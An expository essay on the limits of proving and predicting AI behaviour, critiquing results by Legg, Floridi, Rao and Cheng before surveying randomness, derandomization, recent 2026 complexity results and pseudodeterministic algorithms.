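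Legg's theorem also depends on sequences that no real computer could produce. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program writes the *n*th bit within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, apart from a few early bits. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps, then uses the first one, in a fixed order, that matches those bits to predict the next. After 20 bits this can take about four trillion steps, and each further bit multiplies the work by four. So a general predictor can be very short if it is also impossibly slow. If the measure of complexity counts running time as well as length, the bit-flipping proof applies again, and a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. This connects generality with the resources an agent needs, but not with how hard the agent is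 to predict.

### What nobody can prove about a predictor

Legg's other main result is a limit on what can be proved about predictors. Any formal system of axioms that proves no false statements and can express claims about predictors has a value of *n* beyond which it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search all possible proofs in order, find one, and print the predictor it describes. The program would need only the axioms and *n*, so its length would be a constant plus roughly log *n*. The predictor's complexity would then be no greater than that, but the earlier theorem requires it to be about *n*, which is a contradiction when *n* is large. Legg estimates that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

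People know exactly how Legg's own predictor works, but beyond the limit they cannot prove that they have the right value of *h*. The result therefore rules out a proof of nearly unlimited competence, but not a proof of a bound on behaviour. For example, a proof that a chess program makes only legal moves holds however complex the predictor that chooses between them.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that complexity blocks proofs of safety. He combines an input, the system's output and a safety policy into one string *x*, and shows that for large enough *n* no sound verifier can prove the statement "*x* complies with the policy and *K*(*x*) > *n*". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. But Gregory Chaitin had already shown that the second half, *K*(*x*) > *n*, is unprovable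 by itself for large *n*, so Hasan's result doesn't show that compliance is unprovable. If the policy is that no order may exceed $1 million, and the system responds to a billion bits of random market data with an order for $500,000, a verifier can prove compliance by comparing two numbers. Hasan also recommends that systems attach a proof to each output, which would be impossible for complex cases if his conclusion were correct.

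### Certainty and learning

A different argument comes from probability theory. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *A* after an observation *B*:

*P*(*A* | *B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*).

Under Bayes' theorem, if an agent is certain about *A*, so that *P*(*A*) is 0 or 1, no observation *B* can change that belief, provided that *P*(*B*) is not 0. Since a capable agent has to learn from a varied world, some engineers conclude that intelligence and certainty are incompatible.

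Suppose a driverless taxi has hit someone, and its software must work out whether the person is under the car. Each sensor reading is 1,000 times more likely if someone is there than if no one is, and the readings are independent. If the software starts with a probability of one in a million, one reading raises it to about one in a thousand, two readings to one half, and three to 99.9%. But if the designers had "proved" from a model of the car that nobody could fit underneath, and set the probability to 0, no number of readings would raise it.

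This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but only about things that might be false. Suppose the taxi's program caps every speed command at 50 km/h, and the taxi assigns this fact a probability of 1. It also has 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about how the road affects its braking, and each test rules out half of those that remain. After ten tests it has found the right one, and its certainty about the cap has not slowed its learning. The taxi has lost only the ability to discover that the cap doesn't work. If the cap depends on a part that could break, the taxi should assign this fact a probability slightly below 1.

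The argument also concerns the agent's own beliefs, whereas verifiable predictability concerns what people know about the agent. A program that applies Bayes' rule can be uncertain about everything and still be exactly predictable to anyone who has its code and data. Its designers can also be certain that it will never issue a command above 50 km/h, even if the program has no beliefs about its own commands.

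A more serious objection is that a proof applies to a model, not directly to the physical world. Engineers can prove that the program never commands more than 50 km/h, but the taxi may still go faster on a steep hill if its brakes fail. Manufacturers build computer chips to match a model so closely that a proof about the software is usually a reliable guide to what the chip will do. A model of a city street has to be fitted to a street that already exists, and it will leave things out. A guarantee about what happens in an open environment therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can prove, and a broader environment generally requires more of them. This weakens guarantees about outcomes much more than bounds on the commands a program issues. Simple machines have the same problem, since even a robot lawnmower with three rules can run over something its designers didn't anticipate.

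### Floridi's conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, tried to turn the conflict between breadth and certainty into a formula. He treats an AI system *M* as a function *f<sub>M</sub>* from a set of inputs *I* to a set of outputs *O*, and writes Spec(*x*) for the correct answer to input *x*. The system's certainty is

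*C*(*M*) = 1 − sup<sub>*x* ∈ *I*</sub> Pr[*f<sub>M</sub>*(*x*) ≠ Spec(*x*)],

which is 1 minus the probability of error on the input that the system handles worst. Its scope is *S*(*M*) = *K*(*I*) + *K*(*O*), the Kolmogorov complexity of the input set plus that of the output set. The conjecture is that some constant *k* satisfies *C*(*M*) · *S*(*M*) ≤ *k* for every "sufficiently expressive" system. A system with a scope greater than *k* could then never reach a certainty of 1, and Floridi infers that no amount of training or engineering could remove all its errors.

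Floridi corrected the formula after publication and thanked Alberto Messina for pointing out mistakes. The current version specifies that *k* is less than 1, which causes a new problem. Floridi's example of a system with very small scope is a calculator for single-digit numbers. Such a calculator can be right every time, so its certainty is 1 and the conjecture requires its scope to be less than one bit. But describing its inputs and outputs takes more than one bit in any ordinary programming language.

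In *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), the engineer Generoso Immediato objected that the conjecture was useless in practice. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers cannot measure a system's scope, and he thought nobody could prove or disprove the formula. A few months later, he disproved it in *No Universal Hyperbola* (2025). The paper first uses the standard version of Kolmogorov complexity in which each program must mark its own end. No program can then be empty, so *I* and *O* each contribute at least one bit and every system has a scope of at least 2. With *k* below 1, the conjecture would limit every system's certainty to less than one half, so each system would get some input wrong more than half the time.

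Immediato constructs a counterexample for the version of Kolmogorov complexity without end markers. He chooses an output set whose shortest description is as long as he likes, and a system that gives the specified answer to every input, as a lookup table would. The system's certainty is 1, and its scope has no upper limit. He states the result for *k* below 1, but the same construction works for any fixed *k*. Floridi could reply that a lookup table is not "sufficiently expressive", but he doesn't define that term formally, and he would need a definition that excludes such systems for some reason other than their perfect accuracy.

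The measure of scope is also a poor guide to breadth. The set of all texts of up to a million characters is enormous, but a short phrase describes it completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. A set of 1,000 randomly chosen strings of 1,000 bits each has a complexity of nearly a million bits, but a system that accepts only those strings is very narrow. By Floridi's measure, a language model that accepts any text can therefore have a smaller input scope than a short lookup table. Messina suggested using Shannon information instead, which depends on how many inputs there are and how likely each one is. This would fix the problem with large, regular sets, but the conjecture would still fail. If all pairs of 64-bit numbers are equally likely, a circuit that adds them has 128 bits of input information and can be right every time. A circuit that adds long enough numbers would exceed any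 fixed *k*.

Floridi's measure of certainty also has two problems. A deterministic system is either right or wrong about each input, so its certainty is 0 if it makes a single mistake in a trillion cases and 1 if it makes none. The smooth curve he draws between certainty and scope cannot describe such systems. He also says that a certainty of 1 entails a formal guarantee, but his formula measures how often the system is wrong, and a program might never make a mistake without anyone being able to prove it.

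### Answering only when sure

Floridi supports his conjecture with several older results, including Rice's theorem and the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across every conceivable task. He also cites the finding from learning theory that a learner needs more examples to find a good hypothesis when it considers a richer set of them. These results about learning limit what a learner can achieve without suitable assumptions or enough data, but they don't prevent anyone from checking an answer the learner has found.

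A system could accept any mathematical statement of up to a million characters, search for a proof for an hour, perhaps using a large neural network that nobody understands, and pass any proof it finds to a small, reliable checker. If the checker accepts the proof, the system reports that the statement is true. Otherwise it answers "don't know". This system would be broad and would never assert anything false. Floridi contrasts Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, with AlphaCode, a language model that writes programs without guaranteeing that they are correct. But people can combine the two approaches by having a language model write proofs for Coq to check.

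Whether this system satisfies Floridi's conjecture depends on how Spec treats "don't know". If it counts as an error, the system's certainty is 0, and if it counts as acceptable, the certainty is 1. Abstaining lowers the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, but neither number measures this. Floridi suggests that evaluators report both coverage and confidence. With this kind of system, extra computation can increase coverage without adding any false answers. An agent of this kind with little time to search will abstain more often, so it will give fewer answers but not less reliable ones.

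Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. An accurate and trusted system must therefore sometimes abstain even when people know the answer.

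In the simplest version of the proof, a system *A* judges whether programs always stop, and someone writes a program that runs forever if *A* says it stops and otherwise stops at once. An accurate *A* can therefore never say that this program stops, although anyone who trusts *A* can work out that it does. There is also a version with a time limit. For any limit of *T* steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that people can easily prove will not finish within *T* steps, but *A* must answer "don't know" unless *A* itself runs for nearly *T* steps.

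People solve these problems by assuming that *A* is accurate. A designer can add that assumption to the system, but this creates a new system, and someone can write a program of the same kind for it. The loss is narrow because these programs all refer to the system that evaluates them. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of other problems. For example, a proof assistant that can't answer certain questions about itself may still be able to verify the software of an aircraft.

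### Explanations that are simpler than the system

People often try to predict a complicated system by finding a simpler description of what it does. Rao (2025) proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that a sufficiently simpler description must be wrong for at least one input. He treats the system as a function *f* and the description as a function *g* meant to give the same outputs. His Complexity Gap Theorem states that if *K*(*g*), the length of the shortest program that computes *g*, is less than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for some input *x*. If *g* agreed with *f* everywhere, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not exceed *K*(*g*) by more than that constant.

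The theorem guarantees only one disagreement. Suppose a system answers "no" to every 1,000-bit input except one randomly chosen password. The explanation "it always answers 'no'" is far simpler than the system and is right about every input but one. This exception hardly matters for statistical predictability, but it could matter a great deal for a bound on behaviour, because an attacker might know the password.

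*K*(*f*) depends only on what the system does, so two programs that always give the same outputs have the same *K*(*f*), even if one takes a second and the other a year. The theorem therefore cannot show that the faster program is harder to explain. A network with billions of parameters may also compute a function with a much shorter description that nobody has found.

Rao also estimates how much longer an explanation becomes as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a function's inputs are each between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most one unit for each unit of distance between input points. One way to describe the function to within 0.1 is to divide the input space into a grid and list one value for each cell. This takes 64 cells with two inputs and about a trillion with ten. Some functions do need descriptions that grow this quickly, but others don't. A function that always returns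 0 has a short, exact description, and the average of ten inputs is also easy to describe. Rao's lower bound therefore cannot hold for all functions of this kind, as Rao claims it does.

An observer may not need a complete explanation. Rao points out that a description of how a system behaves near one input can be much simpler than a description of the whole system. For example, a bank could explain which changes to a customer's application would have altered its decision without explaining every other decision. A bound can also be simpler, because it does not have to reproduce the system's outputs. "This program never places an order above $1 million" can be true for every input, yet it is much shorter than any complete description of the program. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That follows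 only if the explanation has to match the system's output in every case, and a regulator could ask for a bound instead.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than Rao and argues that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture. A complete explanation of a model would be a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the type of AI that programmers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

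The failure of expert systems shows that the rules people wrote were inadequate, but it doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be. A computer runs a language model by following explicit arithmetic instructions, each of which a person could read and carry out. If those instructions count as readable rules, then some readable rules do match the model's abilities. If "readable" means short enough for a person to understand as a whole, Cheng may be right that no such account of a language model exists, but that failure doesn't prove it. His conclusion also goes further than his premises allow, because some of a model's valuable abilities may be easy to explain even if no one can explain everything it does. For example, adding numbers correctly is useful, and schoolchildren learn the rules for it.

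Cheng also argues that the obstacle is one of principle, because separate rules cannot capture variables that continuously affect one another. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut at any moment depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the sharpness of the blade and many other linked variables. But digital computers simulate such systems in small, separate steps, and for a fixed period, smaller steps and more precise numbers can usually make the error as small as required. The resulting calculation may still be far too long for a person to follow, so someone who has to supervise Cook Ding, or a language model with a similar skill, may never be able to give a complete account of how that skill works.

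Cheng doesn't think this makes such systems impossible to use safely. He values research that explains parts of a model, and he recommends limits on what the model is permitted to do, because these don't depend on its internal state. If a bank's computers reject every payment request from a language model, the model cannot move money through them, even if nobody can explain why it writes what it does.

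## What random choices buy, and whether they can be removed

An agent that chooses at random is hard to predict by design, so its random choices are worthwhile only if they save resources. They provably save a great deal on some tasks. For others, most computer scientists expect a deterministic program could do nearly as well, though they have not proved it.

### Files, caches and agreement

Suppose two computers each hold a file of *n* bits and need to check whether the files are identical. Without random choices, they must exchange at least *n* bits in the worst case. If they exchanged fewer, there would be more possible files than possible sequences of messages. For some pair of different files *x* and *y*, the computers would therefore exchange the same messages when both held *x* as when both held *y*. They would also exchange those messages when one held *x* and the other *y*, and would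 wrongly report a match.

With random choices, the two computers can compare their files using a number of bits proportional to log *n*. One computer treats its file as a number, picks a random prime, and sends the prime along with the remainder after dividing the number by it. The other computer checks whether its own file leaves the same remainder. For files of one gigabyte (8 billion bits) and a random prime below 2<sup>64</sup>, the message is 128 bits. If the files differ, the test misses this only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has at most 8 billion prime factors, and there are about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> primes below 2<sup>64</sup>, so the chance of a mistake is less than one in 50 million.

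This works only if the files don't depend on the prime. If the computers always used the same prime, anyone who knew it could construct two different files with the same remainder. Kabanets's *Derandomization vs. Circuit Lower Bounds* names communication problems and cryptography as areas where randomness can't be removed in general. Cryptography needs randomness because a secret key doesn't protect anything if outsiders can predict it.

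Random choices also help a computer manage its fast memory, or cache. The cache holds *k* pages of data, and when a program needs a page that isn't there, the computer must evict one without knowing which pages the program will need next. In 1985 Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan showed that an opponent can force any deterministic rule to load *k* times as many pages as an ideal rule that knows the future. The opponent uses only *k* + 1 pages and always requests the one missing from the cache. The deterministic rule loads a page on every request, while the ideal rule loads one at most once in *k* requests. The best randomized rules reduce the ratio to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*, which is about ln *k*. For a cache of 1,000 pages, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 7.5.

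This opponent knows the rule but has to choose all the requests before the computer makes its random choices. An opponent who could see the cache after each choice would again request the missing page every time. But most programs tend to reuse the pages they used recently, so evicting the page left unused for longest, a simple deterministic rule, usually does far better than its worst case.

Random choices can even make possible a task that is impossible without them. Suppose several processors each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of these values, though messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive and a processor may crash. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, even if at most one processor crashes, because the others cannot tell a crashed processor from a slow one.

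In a randomized protocol that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, processors vote in rounds, and a processor that sees no clear majority flips a coin to choose its next vote. With five processors, the new votes all match with probability at least 1/16 in each round, so the chance that they never match in 100 rounds is below 0.2%. The processors never decide on different values, so the protocol satisfies a strict bound on behaviour, and chance affects only which value they choose and how long they take. Deterministic protocols can also reach agreement, without coin flips, if designers assume that messages eventually start to arrive within some time limit.

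### Matching pennies

The opponent in the cache example gains by predicting the computer's choices, and the simplest form of this is the game of matching pennies. Ann and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the choices match, and Bob wins a dollar from Ann if they differ. If Ann can predict Bob's choice with probability *q*, she wins an average of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 dollars per round, which is 20 cents at 60% accuracy and a dollar at 100%. Bob's average loss therefore depends only on how well Ann can predict him.

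Bob can limit his average loss to zero by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, independently in each round. Game theorists call a plan that gives each action a probability a mixed strategy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that remains the best safeguard even if the opponent knows its probabilities. Bob can therefore publish his probabilities without raising his average loss, as long as Ann can't predict his individual choices.

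In such games, exact predictability reduces performance, but not for reasons of efficiency, since Bob would have to randomize even with unlimited computing power. The loss also depends on who can predict his choices. Bob could generate them from a secret seed and give a copy of the seed to an auditor, who could then predict every choice without Ann being able to predict any.

Without an opponent, randomizing has no such advantage. If one route takes a delivery robot 20 minutes on average and another takes 30, choosing between them by coin flip takes 25 on average, so always taking the faster route is better. Likewise, when a randomized algorithm's inputs come from a fixed distribution, at least one fixed sequence of coin flips does at least as well as the average sequence. But finding that sequence may take far more computation than flipping coins.

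### An unpredictable path to a predictable answer

A randomized algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question can take unpredictable steps and still give a predictable answer. The class BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that some randomized algorithm solves in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input. Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the works of Avi Wigderson* that the choice of one third is arbitrary, because repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make the error probability as small as anyone likes.

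Suppose we run such an algorithm 50 times with fresh coin flips. If each run is wrong with probability 1/3, the probability that at least half of the runs are wrong is

Σ<sub>*j*=25</sub><sup>50</sup> C(50, *j*) (1/3)<sup>*j*</sup> (2/3)<sup>50−*j*</sup> ≈ 0.011,

where C(50, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of 50. The error has fallen from 33% to about 1%, and 500 runs would bring it below one in a trillion. If each run is wrong only 10% of the time, 50 runs already reduce the error to about one in a trillion. With Freivalds's test for matrix products, which can be wrong in only one direction, the chance that 50 runs all miss an error is at most 2<sup>−50</sup>, less than one in a quadrillion.

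An observer can therefore predict the answer without the seed by running her own copy of the program with her own coin flips. The two copies will almost certainly give the same answer, even though they take different steps. This doesn't extend to questions with many acceptable answers. Two runs of a program that looks for a large prime will usually find different primes, unless the program is pseudodeterministic, meaning that it almost always gives the same answer to the same input.

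Leonard Adleman pointed out in 1978 that repetition also makes the coin flips unnecessary in principle. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs of *n* bits, so once enough repetition brings the probability of error on each below 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, the probability that a random sequence of flips fails on at least one of them is below 1. Some sequence must therefore give the right answer on all of them. A program with that sequence built in would need no random choices for inputs of that length, but nobody knows a fast general way to find the sequence.

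### From hard functions to pseudorandom bits

The obvious way to remove an algorithm's random choices, or derandomize it, is to run it with every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. With 1,000 flips, this takes about 10<sup>301</sup> runs. Barak and colleagues report that no one has proved a better bound than this exponential one for all of BPP. It is an open question whether a polynomial slowdown is always enough, that is, whether P = BPP.

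A pseudorandom generator would make the search much shorter. It is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no small circuit can distinguish from a truly random one. (A circuit here is a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" operations, and its size is the number of operations.) If an algorithm erred on at most a third of truly random strings but on at least half of the generator's strings, it could be used to tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. We can therefore run the algorithm once with each seed and take the majority answer. If the algorithm needs a million random bits and the generator's seeds have 40, this takes about a trillion runs instead of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> needed to try every random string.

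Such generators can be built from functions that are hard to compute. If no small circuit can predict a one-bit function *f*(*x*) from *x* noticeably better than chance, then no small circuit can reliably distinguish *f*(*x*) from a fresh coin flip, even when given *x*. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson obtained many such bits from one seed by applying *f* to many selections of the seed's bits, chosen so that any two selections share only a few bits.

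For example, we can arrange a 25-bit seed in a 5 × 5 grid. Each selection takes one bit from every column, at heights given by a polynomial of degree at most two in arithmetic modulo 5. There are 125 of these polynomials, and two different ones agree in at most two columns, so the seed yields 125 output bits from selections that share at most two bits. The small overlap means that knowing the other outputs helps very little in guessing any given one. (Every function of five bits is easy to compute, so a real generator needs much larger selections.)

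Nisan and Wigderson needed a function that is hard to guess on nearly half of its inputs. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that a function that is hard only in the worst case is enough. Impagliazzo's *Hardness as Randomness* describes the usual steps. The first step extends the function to a polynomial of low degree. If some circuit computed the polynomial correctly at almost every point, we could find its value at any point *v* by running the circuit at random points on a line through *v* and interpolating. We could then compute the original function on every input, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard. The next step combines the values at several independent points into one bit, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and this bit is almost impossible to guess.

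The final theorem states that P = BPP if some function computable in time 2<sup>*O*(*n*)</sup> requires circuits of size 2<sup>*δn*</sup>, for some constant *δ* > 0 and every input length *n*. Impagliazzo considers this strong evidence for P = BPP, because otherwise circuits can always shorten exponentially long computations. The theorem connects two of the sources of unpredictability, because if no small circuit can shorten certain long computations, fast algorithms for yes-or-no questions don't need coin flips.

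### What it costs in time

Even if P = BPP, a program that takes *n* steps with random choices could take *n*<sup>10</sup> without them. The known slowdown varies by problem. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a randomized method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables can all be met at once, where each condition involves at most three variables. His method takes roughly (4/3)<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and in 2011 Robin Moser and Dominik Scheder removed its random choices with almost no slowdown. The slowdown is larger for testing whether a number is prime. For a number of *b* bits, one round of the usual randomized test takes about *b*<sup>2</sup> steps, while the best deterministic method with a proven polynomial bound takes about *b*<sup>6</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors.

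A general method runs the algorithm once for every seed. Shaltiel and Viola (2023) explain in *On Hardness Assumptions Needed for "Extreme High-End" PRGs and Fast Derandomization* that a generator for an algorithm with *m* steps needs seeds of at least about log *m* bits, which means about *m* seeds and *m*² steps in total. In 2021 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell reduced the number of steps for randomized algorithms that run for longer than it takes to read their input. They assumed that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that certain problems stay hard even for programs with a large amount of stored advice. Under these assumptions, every such algorithm that takes *T* steps on *n*-bit inputs has a deterministic version that takes about *n* · *T* steps, so *n*³ steps would become about *n*⁴. If the deterministic version only has to be right on average, the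 extra factor shrinks from *n* to *n*<sup>*ε*</sup>, where *ε* can be any positive constant.

Chen and Tell also argued that in the worst case nobody can do much better than the factor *n*. This would support the tradeoff claim, because the slowdown from removing random choices would grow with the task. Their argument uses univariate identity testing, the problem of deciding whether two short programs describe the same polynomial. Each program describes a polynomial of degree *n* in one variable, using about *n* additions and multiplications modulo a prime. A randomized test compares the polynomials at one random value, which takes about *n* steps. Different polynomials of degree *n* agree on at most *n* values, so if the prime is larger than 100*n*, the test is wrong less than 1% of the time. The known deterministic test compares the polynomials at *n* + 1 values, which takes about *n*²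 steps, or a trillion instead of a million when *n* is one million.

No one has proved that a faster deterministic test is impossible. But *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (2016) showed that one with *n*<sup>2−*ε*</sup> steps would yield a surprisingly fast nondeterministic algorithm for counting the inputs that make a circuit output 1. (A nondeterministic algorithm may receive a hint, which it must check.) For a circuit with *v* inputs and depth much smaller than *v*, the algorithm would take about 2<sup>(1−*ε*/2)*v*</sup> steps, instead of trying all 2<sup>*v*</sup> possible inputs. Chen and Tell assumed that such savings are impossible even for *k*-SAT formulas, in which each condition involves at most *k* variables. Their assumption, a counting version of the strong exponential time hypothesis, states that for every *ε* > 0 there is some *k* for which no nondeterministic algorithm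 can count the solutions of *k*-SAT formulas with *v* variables in 2<sup>(1−*ε*)*v*</sup> steps.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

That assumption is now known to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some constant *c* > 0. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that makes no random choices and also counts the solutions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by Fortnow and Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of *k*-SAT formulas for every fixed *k*. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes

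2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

steps. For large enough *n* this is less than 2<sup>(1−*ε*)*n*</sup> for every *ε* below 1. An algorithm that needs no hint also counts as a nondeterministic algorithm, since it can ignore the hint. Chen and Tell's argument that the factor *n* is optimal has therefore lost its support.

Their conclusion may still be true. As the blog post points out, refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute its implications, and the refutation doesn't provide a faster identity test. The link between identity testing and circuits also still holds. If counting for general low-depth circuits takes nearly 2<sup>*v*</sup> steps, even with hints, then some algorithms still lose a factor of about *n* when their random choices are removed. This assumption is weaker than the *k*-SAT assumption that failed, because *k*-SAT formulas are a special case of such circuits. The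 new algorithms don't refute it, since rewriting a general circuit as a *k*-SAT formula usually adds a variable for each operation, which can cancel the savings. It could also turn out to be false, though, since the *k*-SAT assumption seemed safe until October 2026.

Many other results that relied on ETH need only small corrections. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis that Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length *L* in 2<sup>*L*<sup>1−*ε*</sup></sup> steps for any constant *ε* > 0. Under ETH, no algorithm could colour the *n* points of a network with three colours, so that no neighbours match, in 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> steps, where *o*(*n*) means anything that grows more slowly than *n*. Under the older hypothesis, no algorithm can do it in 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps.

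This repair doesn't help with a bound like *n*² for identity testing. That bound comes from translating a formula with *v* variables into a problem of size *n* = 2<sup>*v*/2</sup>, so that 2<sup>*v*</sup> steps become *n*² steps. If we know only that the formula takes 2<sup>*v*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, the translation gives a bound that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, which is less than the time it takes to read the input.

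The refutation has little effect on practical running times. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the new exponent would equal *n* for a formula with 65,536 variables, so there would be no saving. The exponent would fall to *n*/2 only at 2<sup>256</sup> variables, far more than any computer could store.

### Memory and parallel processors

The question is settled for memory. The class L contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. That is enough to store a few positions in the input and a few counters. BPL is the randomized version of L, and RL is the randomized version whose algorithms can be wrong only when the correct answer is yes.

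A maze shows why random choices might save memory. To find out whether a maze with *n* rooms has a route from entrance to exit, a walker can wander at random for a few times *n*³ steps, remembering only her current room and the number of steps she has taken. If a route exists, she will probably find it. The obvious deterministic method is to mark every room she has visited, which takes *n* bits. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a deterministic method for mazes that needs only logarithmic memory, but it doesn't cover every problem in BPL.

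OpenAI released a proof that L = RL = BPL in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported the next day. Within about ten days it added a version for the proof checker Lean, according to the same blog's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The previous record, by William Hoza, required memory proportional to log<sup>3/2</sup> *n* / √(log log *n*). *What the Machine Invented* (2026) explains that earlier methods had to store a hierarchy of seeds, and that the new one avoids this by correcting the probabilities of the random walk in stages. The proof means that removing random choices increases memory use by at most a constant factor. It may increase running time much more, because a program with *c* log *n* bits of memory can run for about *n<sup>c</sup>* steps, and removing random choices can increase *c*.

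Random choices can also help processors work in parallel. Suppose an agency has *n* workers and *n* jobs, knows who can do which job, and wants to fill every job. For 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible assignments, but ordinary algorithms solve the problem in polynomial time. Many processors could be far faster, but they might work towards different complete assignments, and pieces of two assignments may not fit together.

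In the 1980s Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani solved this coordination problem by giving each of the *m* possible worker–job pairs a random weight between 1 and 2*m*. If a complete assignment exists, then with probability at least one half exactly one has the lowest total weight, so all the processors can look for that one. In June 2026 Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf showed how to do without the random weights. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that this places the problem in NC, the class of problems with very fast parallel algorithms. Whether it belonged to NC had been an open question since the 1980s.

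### Where P = BPP stands

P = BPP remains unproved, though most specialists believe it. The refutation of ETH shows that 3-SAT doesn't require exponentially large circuits, so 3-SAT can't be the hard function that the theorem of Impagliazzo and Wigderson requires. The theorem still holds, and other candidates remain, such as the problem of deciding whether a given program stops within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Nobody has connected that problem to 3-SAT closely enough for the new algorithms to apply.

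Another result from 2026 brings a proof somewhat closer. The best-known problem in BPP without a fast deterministic algorithm is identity testing for polynomials with many variables. In *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*, Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved that if the permanent requires more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, then a deterministic algorithm can test formulas (expressions that never reuse an intermediate result) in subexponential time. The permanent is a sum of products of a matrix's entries, like the determinant but without minus signs. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix does require that many, at least 2<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> for some constant *c* > 0, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports.

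Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved, in the other direction, that a polynomial-time deterministic identity test would imply either that the permanent is hard in this sense or that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains a problem without polynomial-size circuits. Researchers took this as a sign that derandomization would be hard. Since the permanent is now known to be hard, such a test would no longer have to imply a new lower bound. Barak and colleagues explain that a stronger form of P = BPP, which also covers algorithms that give no clear majority answer on some inputs, would still imply the statement about NEXP. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), researchers haven't yet proved even much weaker bounds of that kind.

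## The price of giving the same answer every time

Even a proof that P = BPP would cover only yes-or-no questions, on which correct runs must agree. Many other tasks, which complexity theorists call search problems, have several acceptable answers. For example, a timetabling program may return any timetable without clashes, so two correct runs may return different ones.

Suppose a program needs a prime number of exactly 1,000 bits. About one in 700 numbers of that length is prime, so the program can pick numbers at random and test each one until it finds a prime. But there are about 10<sup>298</sup> primes to choose from, so two runs will almost certainly find different ones. Taking the most common answer from many runs doesn't help, because no answer is likely to come up twice.

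In 2011 Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser proposed looking for randomized algorithms that avoid this. A correct algorithm *A* is pseudodeterministic if, for every input *x*, two runs with independent random choices *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> satisfy

Pr[*A*(*x*, *r*<sub>1</sub>) = *A*(*x*, *r*<sub>2</sub>)] ≥ 2/3.

Each input then has a standard answer that most runs return, so majority voting works again and an observer can predict the answer without knowing the seed.

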